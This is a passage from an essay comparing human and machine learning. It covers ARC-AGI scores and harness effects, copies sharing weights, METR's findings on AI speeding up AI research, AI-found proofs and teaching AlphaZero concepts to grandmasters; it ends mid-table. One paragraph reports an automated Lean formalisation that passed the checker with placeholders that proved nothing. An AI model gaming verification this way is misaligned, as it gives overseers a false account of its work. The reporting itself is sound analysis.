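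Puzzles that need little outside knowledge offer another way to compare machines with people. In ARC-AGI-1, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small network from scratch on about 1,000 of these puzzles, with the answers to the test puzzles hidden. After an hour and a half on one graphics card, the network solved 44% of the test puzzles. It solved 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

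People solve such puzzles after seeing far fewer of them, but unlike Vakde's network, they have spent their lives handling objects and noticing patterns. People do seem to learn more from each example, but how much more is unclear, and 100,000 times is probably too high.

### Copies that share what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks machines can more than make up for this by sharing what they learn. He argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital hardware lets engineers run the same network on thousands of machines, where each copy can study different data. The copies then average the changes to their weights, so every copy benefits from all the data.

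People cannot share what they have learned directly, because it depends on the particular cells and connections of one brain. Someone else can learn it only by imitating what that person says and does, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". He thinks chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person because they share what they learn.

The averaging works because all the copies start with the same weights. Suppose there are N copies, and each computes the error on its own data, L₁ for the first copy and so on up to L_N. By the training rule described earlier, the average change to a weight w is

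−η × (∂L₁/∂w + ∂L₂/∂w + … + ∂L_N/∂w) / N

A single network that studied all N sets of data before taking one step would have made exactly the same change. A sceptic can therefore fairly say that Hinton's copies only do the work of one very fast reader with a very good memory. But a person would have to start about 300,000 years earlier to match them.

Ferenc Huszár, a Cambridge machine learning researcher who co-wrote the study of chess networks in unfamiliar positions, objects that copying helps only if each copy learns enough from each interaction. The break-even point is easy to work out. If a copy learns a fraction e of what a person would learn from the same hour of experience, and pooling loses nothing, then

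what N copies learn in an hour / what one person learns = N × e

A learner that is 100,000 times less efficient than a person has e = 1/100,000, so it needs the experience of 100,000 copies to match one person. A thousand copies would learn 1% as much as the person, and a million would learn ten times as much. If the machine were only 100 times less efficient, a thousand copies would learn ten times as much as the person.

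Huszár's objection matters little where experience is plentiful, as it is with text. It matters more in medicine, where there may not be 100,000 patients with a rare disease for the copies to treat. A doctor who has seen 20 such patients might then know more than all the copies together. The objection also applies to robots that have to practise in real kitchens, but not to AlphaZero, which could generate as many games as it needed by playing itself.

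Averaging also loses some of what individual copies learn. Suppose one copy in a thousand comes across a fact that would change a certain weight by 0.5, while the data of the other 999 would leave that weight alone. The average change is 0.0005, so the copy that found the fact loses nearly all of what it learned and the others gain very little. Engineers can compensate by taking larger steps, but steps that are too large make training unstable. Averaging is good at cancelling random errors, as it is with repeated measurements, but each extra copy helps less than the one before. Huszár's inefficient learner would therefore need at least 100,000 copies.

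Most chatbots do not learn this way while people are using them, either. Their weights stay fixed, and what a copy picks up in one conversation usually stays there unless the developer uses the record in later training. Hinton's description fits training much better.

### Games without instructions

A chatbot with fixed weights can still learn within a single task by keeping track of what it has tried and what happened. ARC-AGI-3 tests this by giving players games they have never seen, without explaining the rules or the aim. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, launched the test in March 2026.

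Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player may have up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, and has to find out what they do. In a typical game, the player might move a block, discover that it changes something elsewhere on the screen, and guess what arrangement will complete the level. The early levels are easy and teach the basic mechanics, which later levels combine. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, the designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only basic ideas about objects, space, motion and purposeful behaviour. They also rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

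Of the 135 games, the foundation published 25, uses 55 to test companies' models and keeps 55 for its own competition. It made the unpublished games harder than the public ones, and different enough that practice on the public ones should help less.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI system took, then

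score for a level = (h / a)²

An AI system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns (1/2)² = 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns (1/10)² = 1%. Without the squaring, the first system would get 50%, which the designers thought too generous. In the official tests, the run stops at five times the baseline, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a player who matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

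ARC Prize changed two parts of this scoring in April 2026. The baseline had been the second-best human result on each level, which one lucky early choice could decide, as ARC Prize explained in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The new baseline is the median among the people who completed the level. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a player who did very well on most levels could make up for a poor one. It put the effect at about half a percentage point. The change of baseline could matter more for a system that plays about as well as people. If the second-best person took eight actions, and the median person and the system each took 12, the system would score 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

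### From under 1% to nearly 100%

The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Models were still below 1% in May, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. But Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% at the start of September.

Part of the rise came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, and the model scored 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, which the official harness had cut off, and announced the result in a post titled *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. ARC Prize answered that it gives every company's model the same set-up to keep the comparison fair.

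It has since reported both kinds of result. In its standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next. In the table, the standard scores for November and Gemini come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list of results. That list doesn't show which harness was used, but Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% is well above its standard score, and the list's figures for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra match their adapter runs.

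| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 62.7% for Astra in about two months, which is a very large rise. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports instead compared the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

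The adapter seems to make the comparison with people fairer. People playing these games remember why they made their last move, and would presumably play much worse if they forgot their reasoning after every action. But the adapter may give the model a more exact record of the game than a person could remember, and the people ARC Prize tested had no scratch pad. Some of the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore comes from memory.

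### Did GPT-6 Astra learn faster than people?

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, the model took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games, because it thought the systems would have to explore much more.

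The result is better than it looks in one way, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning at least two people have beaten each one. In its records for the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) finished the whole game. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. A typical member of the public would therefore score well below 100%, and the private games are harder.

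But the people had little reason to save actions. They received $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session, so they earned more by being quick. Pressing a key takes a fraction of a second, and someone in a hurry may well try a few keys instead of working out what they do. A person with an hour per game and a bonus for using few actions might come much closer to the model, but ARC Prize didn't test that. It also compared the model with the median successful player, so we don't know how the model would do against the best.

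This score counts actions but not thinking, so a player who tries ten moves on the screen uses ten actions, while a player who tries them mentally and makes only the best one uses one. GPT-6 Astra wrote itself notes in a kind of algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and what to do next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs that modelled the guards and predicted their patrols. Once a player has a correct model of the rules, it can search for good moves instead of finding them through experience, and a computer searches much faster than a person. GPT-6 Astra's advantage in learning may therefore have come from its advantage in speed.

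GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter and the reasoning setting off, which suggests that long deliberation was not essential. But that run cost $23,457, more than any other adapter run, so the model may have used just as much computing in some other form.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if that covers the 55 games in the test set. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. By that measure people still learn much more cheaply, although the fee mostly pays for their time. The score measures only how much experience a player needs, not the cost.

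### What earlier training contributes

The people came to these games with decades of experience, and the models had trained on trillions of words. The simplest way to see how much that training helps is to compare systems with and without it.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and entered in both of ARC Prize's 2026 competitions. The system tried a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and programs worth reusing, without training any weights on the test games. It scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. The winner of a 2025 preview contest, a small network that learned which actions would change the screen, scored 12.58%, though that contest used different games, so the comparison is rough.

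ARC-AGI-2 allows a closer comparison. Frieder's system scored 87.22 on its public leaderboard, while Faisal reports a score of 35.69 for a network trained from scratch. The two differ in size as well as in earlier training, since the network trained from scratch had 76 million weights and the language model in Frieder's system had 176 billion. Frieder also credits the result to many design choices. Still, the gap is wide, and it is hard to see how a network could use so many weights without much more data than the puzzles provide.

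The ARC-AGI-3 results and the word counts are compatible because they measure different stages of learning. A model needs far more text in training than a person ever hears, but once trained, it may need less experience than a person to learn something new, such as a game.

A company could have a model generate thousands of games like the public ones, practise on them and learn the common tricks, which would make a new game less new to the model than it appears. *ARC-AGI-3* warns about this and gives evidence that something similar happened with the earlier puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 worked on one, its reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the numbers that ARC puzzles use, although the instructions had not mentioned them. The private games are meant to limit the benefit of such practice, and ARC Prize has not shown how much of it GPT-6 Astra had. The result would still mean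 something if the model had practised, because people who play many puzzle games presumably get better at new ones too, but ARC Prize did not choose its human players for their experience.

Even if a system succeeds at these games without special practice, that success may not carry over to messier work. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of neural networks, called the system impressive but said nobody knew how robustly it could model new situations. He expected many problems in open-ended tasks. ARC Prize stresses that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they do not represent real-world complexity. A new nurse, for example, can't undo a mistake and may not see its effects for a week.

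Where the ability does carry over, it weakens Huszár's objection. If a copy can learn a new game in half as many actions as a person, e is about 2, and a single copy is past the break-even point. A thousand copies could each learn a different game and read one another's files of confirmed rules, so they would not have to average their weights. A rare discovery would then reach the other copies intact, though a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

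### Changing how machines learn

People have improved their learning with writing, schools and better textbooks, but they have not been able to change how their brain cells learn. Engineers can change how a machine learns whenever they find a better method. So if people learn more from each example today, that advantage may be temporary.

How temporary depends on the pace of research. Suppose a machine needs 100,000 times as much data as a person, and better methods cut the amount threefold each year. The gap would close after

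log(100,000) / log(3) ≈ 10.5 years

At twice that pace, it would take a little over five years. These are only illustrations. Better algorithms have cut the *computing* needed for a given performance about threefold a year, but there is no comparable figure for data.

AI systems may now be speeding up that research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though it thought other factors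 had mattered more in late 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without it would be about 1.2 times the old one.

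The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear.

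A model's scores can rise faster because its developers gave it better data or more practice on problems with checkable answers, even if it learns no more from each example than its predecessor did. We can't tell from METR's public findings whether faster improvement comes from these changes or from better learning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster.

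AI may also help with the research largely by speeding it up, for example by writing code and running experiments sooner. That could still produce a machine that learns better, since a faster search through possible learning methods should find good ones earlier. Bostrom relies on the same possibility when he claims that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others.

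## Mathematics: new ideas or faster work?

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 knew how to win every game they set, but in 2026 AI systems also solved several famous mathematical problems that no person had solved, including some that specialists had worked on for decades. A machine might do this by making more attempts than people have time for, which would be an advantage in speed. It might know more mathematics than any one person, an advantage in learning. Or it might have an idea that experts had missed although they knew the same facts, an advantage in analysis. The finished proof could look the same in each case, so telling them apart requires evidence of how the machine found it.

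### Telling an idea from a long search

The most direct test is to count the attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.1% and N = 3,000, the chance of at least one success is 95%. Without a record of the failures, readers can't tell a system that needs 3,000 attempts to reach that chance from one that reaches it in a single attempt.

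Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, offer a test that works without such a count. It comes from one of the nine co-authors, Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge. Gowers would measure how hard a proof is by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

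2^k + t

The 2^k is there because an expert with no hints could try every sequence of k bits. Ten bits allow about 1,000 sequences, and 40 bits about a trillion. Patient search can therefore find a proof that needs short hints. If the proof needs long ones, the searcher also needs good judgment about which sequences to try. Gowers adds that a surprising hint should count for more. A choice between two options normally takes one bit, but if experts give the right option only a 5% chance, the hint that reveals it counts as log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits.

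If the right specialists could have solved the problem together in a few weeks, the machine's advantage was mostly that it knew what all of them knew. Success on a problem that people named in advance is better evidence, because a company that runs its model on a thousand open problems will probably solve some that happen to suit machines.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Points evenly spaced along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A grid can do better if one counts a longer distance. Away from the edges, each grid point has 12 others at distance 5, because 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1 and gives about 6n pairs. Using distances that arise in even more ways, Erdős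 reached about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would happen with any arrangement.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. It found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ does not depend on n. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with numbers from larger systems called number fields, whose richer symmetries create many more differences of length one. The construction needed an infinite sequence of ever larger fields that stay manageable in a technical sense. Number theorists already had such sequences in class field towers, where each field contains the one before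 it.

According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, with no special training in mathematics and no added software for searching through proof strategies. Alon and colleagues report that the model produced the proof "in one shot", and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition. A model can still search through many ideas in one shot. Arul Shankar, a co-author who read the model's reasoning, saw it go quickly through a vast array of ideas, most of them for counterexamples, and become methodical once it reached the crucial one.

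Gowers thinks an expert would have needed only fairly short hints. One would be to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to him. Another, from Sawin, would be to try number fields of increasing degree (a measure of their size) while keeping the primes involved small. Much of the rest was in the literature. Melanie Matchett Wood, another co-author, believes that if someone had assembled the experts who checked the proof and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent on the model's.

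But nobody had, and experts had reasons to look elsewhere. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise the grid is to fix one number field and take larger and larger numbers in it. Every field gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman tried to build a counterexample and thought of letting the field's degree grow, but considered this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Tsimerman suspects that AI systems can work on such approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed.

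The model's advantage here probably came mostly from breadth and patience. Its choice of direction is harder to classify. Shankar attributes it to a mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a habit of attempting constructions. A system that tries enough long shots will sometimes find one that experts wrongly dismissed. The model also missed a simplification that Sawin saw after reading its proof, which used many ordinary primes when one was enough.

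### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map moves points using formulas that only add, subtract and multiply. For example, in two dimensions, (x, y) → (x + y², y) slides each point sideways, and (x, y) → (x − y², y) slides it back. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks the space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, even when the coordinates are complex numbers, points very close together end up in different places. The Jacobian conjecture was that points far apart would then end up in different places too, and that another polynomial map could always undo the first.

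The counterexample of July 2026 is a map in three dimensions that sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The first is easy to check, because the formulas reduce to z, 0 and 0 when x and y are zero.

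The mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the problem to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who gave it to Claude Fable 5. The model worked on it during the football World Cup final on July 19, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with a proof assistant a day later.

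Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find such a map. A general polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a map made of three has 360. Its Jacobian determinant could have degree 18, and for it to be constant, all of its roughly 1,300 non-constant coefficients must be zero. That gives far more equations than unknowns, so a solution this strange seems extremely unlikely. Even if every coefficient of the map had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3^360 maps to try, or about 10^172, and the search would miss this one because its coefficients go up to 12.

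Nobody would search that blindly, though, and mathematicians have since found a structure that helps explain the map. Just as 30 equals 2 × 15, 3 × 10 and 5 × 6, a cubic polynomial with three different linear factors can be written in three ways as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. Yet if the two polynomials in a pair share no root and their scale is fixed, any slightly different pair has a different product. A counterexample needs both of these properties. The remaining step is to cut the space of pairs down to a three-dimensional one that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. One kind of cut works, but Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

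Specialists already knew this kind of algebra, so wider knowledge explains less here than it does for unit distances. The best explanation is probably a good idea about where to look. A computer search restricted to maps with the right symmetry might also have succeeded, but someone would have had to guess the symmetry first.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Suppose a thousand party guests each need a hat in one of ten colours. Many pairs of guests have a rule that matches their colours one to one. For example, if Ana wears red, Ben must wear blue, and if she wears green, he must wear yellow. If some choice of hats obeys every rule, it is easy to find by picking a colour for Ana, following the rules from guest to guest, and starting again with another colour if they clash. But if even the best choice breaks 1% of the rules, this method soon goes wrong, because nobody knows which rules to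 ignore.

The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns parties with very many hat colours. It states that it is NP-hard to tell a party where hats can obey 99% of the rules from one where they can obey only 1%. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge class of problems that seem to have no efficient method. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for many optimization problems, the conjecture implies that even slightly beating one standard method of approximation is NP-hard.

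OpenAI released an AI proof on October 6, 2026, along with more than 370 other results. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, looked at it that night, and her husband, Aaronson, quotes her messages. Proofs in this area usually rely on a code, which writes down an answer redundantly so that a test reading only a few bits catches most wrong answers. The long code, for example, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the colour of a guest's hat, which takes 2^10 = 1,024 bits for ten colours. Moshkovitz wrote that OpenAI's proof uses "a completely new bizarre code" instead of the long code or a later short code. She called the new code's recursive construction "alien craziness".

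The Unique Games result is stronger evidence of a new idea than the unit distance result, because it is a proof. In May, Gowers was relieved to learn that the unit distance result was a counterexample, since a computer might find one by luck, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea. Moshkovitz knew the codes that people had tried and didn't recognise the model's, so the model is unlikely to have found it in earlier work.

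However, her verdict was a first impression, and apparently nobody had yet understood the proof. A construction can seem alien partly because the paper explains it badly, and Moshkovitz found this paper impossible to read without AI help. She still thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist, in which case experts may have been closer to a proof than the strangeness of this one suggests. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone when rumours of OpenAI's proof spread.

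### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is a formula whose zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that all its zeros lie on one line, except for some that are easy to list. In 2026 AI systems approached the problem in several ways, with very different amounts of human help.

In August an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line. The previous figure was 41.6%. Anthropic notes that Claude drew on decades of earlier research. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself vet its approaches, while the staff did little more than encourage it. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for such methods to lead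 to a proof of the hypothesis.

In October, OpenAI's models proved a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof shows that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function are at most 3/8 away from the critical line. Mathematicians had long known only that they are within 1/2.

Alpöge and Claude produced the full proof together in November. In an account quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he set out to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right version of that setting for the real problem. This led them to chains of theta lifts, which carry information from one family of highly symmetric functions to another. To handle the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain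 of √X lifts, so the primes up to a million need a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

By this account, the person judged where to look, and Claude then went much further than he could have. Claude was also far faster than a person. Alpöge's attempts to get a readable text from it ran to over 250,000 pages, according to *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine. Someone who read 30 pages an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need more than four years to read them. Claude's knowledge was also unusually wide. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that the proof contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years. The suggestion about √X looks more like an advantage in analysis, but Alpöge is the only witness to who thought of what, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

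Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for. It is therefore hard to argue that a machine picked the problem because it was easy.

### Elliptic curves, where speed was enough

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. On some curves, a few starting points generate infinitely many solutions in fractions, and the rank is the number of independent starting points needed. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether the rank has a maximum.

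The record rank for an elliptic curve stood at 28 from 2006 until 2024, when Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29. The Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve* (2024) explains that they searched the same family of curves that had produced the earlier record. Curves in this family typically start with 17 independent points. Elkies and Klagsbrun used a sieve to pick out promising candidates, searched those for extra points, and found one with 12 more.

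Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* reports that Claude then found curves of rank 30 and 31, and Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that it needed only days to beat the human record. In October, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on the social network Mathstodon. Quanta Magazine treats the race as a sign of AI's current limits, because the AI-assisted searches extended a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. More time or more computers could have closed this gap, and the people who knew the technique best were ahead again within weeks.

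### Is it only recombination?

A skeptic could describe all these results as very fast recombination of existing ideas. Class field towers were already known, and the Riemann proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument about a related problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, writes that AI often produces its most surprising results by combining "superhuman levels of patience" with knowledge of a vast range of techniques.

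Human discovery also often works this way. Wood remarks that applying ideas from one field to another frequently has powerful results. Daniel Litt, another of the nine co-authors, compares the unit distance disproof to Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, two well-known problems solved by fairly short, clever arguments. Dvir's tools were old, but few mathematicians would say that he therefore had no new idea.

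Recombination also requires judgement, because there are too many combinations to try. If mathematics has 1,000 techniques and a proof applies four of them in the right order, there are 10^12 possible sequences. Claude abandoned 650 ideas on its way to the August result, so it must have ruled out nearly all the others without trying them, as a human expert also does. An expert who spent a week on each idea would get through 650 in 12 and a half years, which is well within a career. Judged only by the number of ideas it tried, Claude may have chosen them no better than a good mathematician and just worked through them faster.

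Such counts are rare. Developers usually announce the proof and leave out the failures, and Wood warns that people who haven't watched AI claim false proofs can easily draw the wrong conclusions from one success. OpenAI's 370-odd results would be more impressive if its models had tried 400 problems than if they had tried 40,000. Litt observes that the best autonomous results so far have come from trying whole lists of problems. About 50 of Erdős's problems were solved in early 2026, some by people, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* notes that several of the solutions were at the level of challenging homework.

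Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on November 23 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP that had been open since the 1970s, and that OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The proofs give different bounds, which suggests that neither is a copy of the other. Luck is a less likely explanation when different models solve the same problem, but both companies may have searched on a huge scale.

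### Where nobody can check the answer

In mathematics, a failed attempt wastes little besides computing. The imaginary system that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would produce about three correct proofs in 3,000 attempts, and a proof assistant could identify them. If the same system wrote 3,000 plans for reforming a country's pensions, somebody would have to pick out the three good ones, which takes the judgement the system was supposed to supply. Much recent training also relies on checkable answers, so Ord thinks performance may level off without them.

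In Epoch AI's early 2026 interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt said that models do better where they can test an idea by writing code, and that they were "just not that good" at number theory. His remark about number theory was soon out of date, perhaps partly because proof assistants let a machine test arguments there too. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that people can definitely test, which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI. That would cover a lot of science and engineering but leave out much of politics and ethics.

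Even in mathematics, a model can satisfy a proof checker without proving the theorem. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes an automated attempt to write the unit distance proof in the formal language Lean. Lean's library lacked the number theory the proof needed, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing.

The proof in OpenAI's Unique Games paper has a Lean certificate, but no program had checked the citations or the clarity of the text, and Moshkovitz found the citations often irrelevant and much of the text unclear. Gowers guesses that AI will soon also be good at building theories, choosing definitions and asking interesting questions. A proof assistant can't be used to check whether a question is interesting, so mathematicians will have to judge that themselves.

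## Can people learn what the machines have found?

People can study a strong move or a proof that a machine has found. If they learn to recognise what made it work, the gap in analysis narrows, but if they can only confirm that the result is right, they will need the machine again for the next problem. Even if David Deutsch is right that people can understand anything that can be explained, how much they can learn in the time they have still matters.

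### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

The most direct test comes from chess. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning about what people already know, and knowledge that people lack. Schut and colleagues set aside computing power and tried to teach grandmasters some of the new reasoning and knowledge.

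They began inside AlphaZero's network. For any position, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the two layers they searched. They represented a concept as a vector v, a list of weights that gives a position a score. To find one, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with one that it had rejected, and looked for a vector with

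v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the layer's numbers t steps into the preferred and the rejected continuation, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (3, 1, 2) after the preferred move and (1, 1, 4) after the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) would score them 3 and 1, so it would satisfy the inequality. Of the vectors that did, Schut and colleagues chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to use only a few of the layer's numbers. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

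This produced many vectors, most of them useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them. One filter tested whether a concept could be taught to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero. The student had to disagree with the finished program on at least 80% of the positions that illustrated the concept, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples also brought it to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training to reach, so for a network, at least, learning an idea can take much less training than discovering it.

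The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so about 17 of 1,000 candidates would have survived both filters. "Novel" here means rare in human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so a grandmaster might already know such an idea but seldom get the chance to use it.

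In a puzzle for one of the surviving concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, where Black can drive it away with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king weaker. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual count of 9 points for 6, and come out better, whereas White would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

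Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Then they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They weren't told what the concepts were, and the puzzles were split at random between the first and last stages.

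| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
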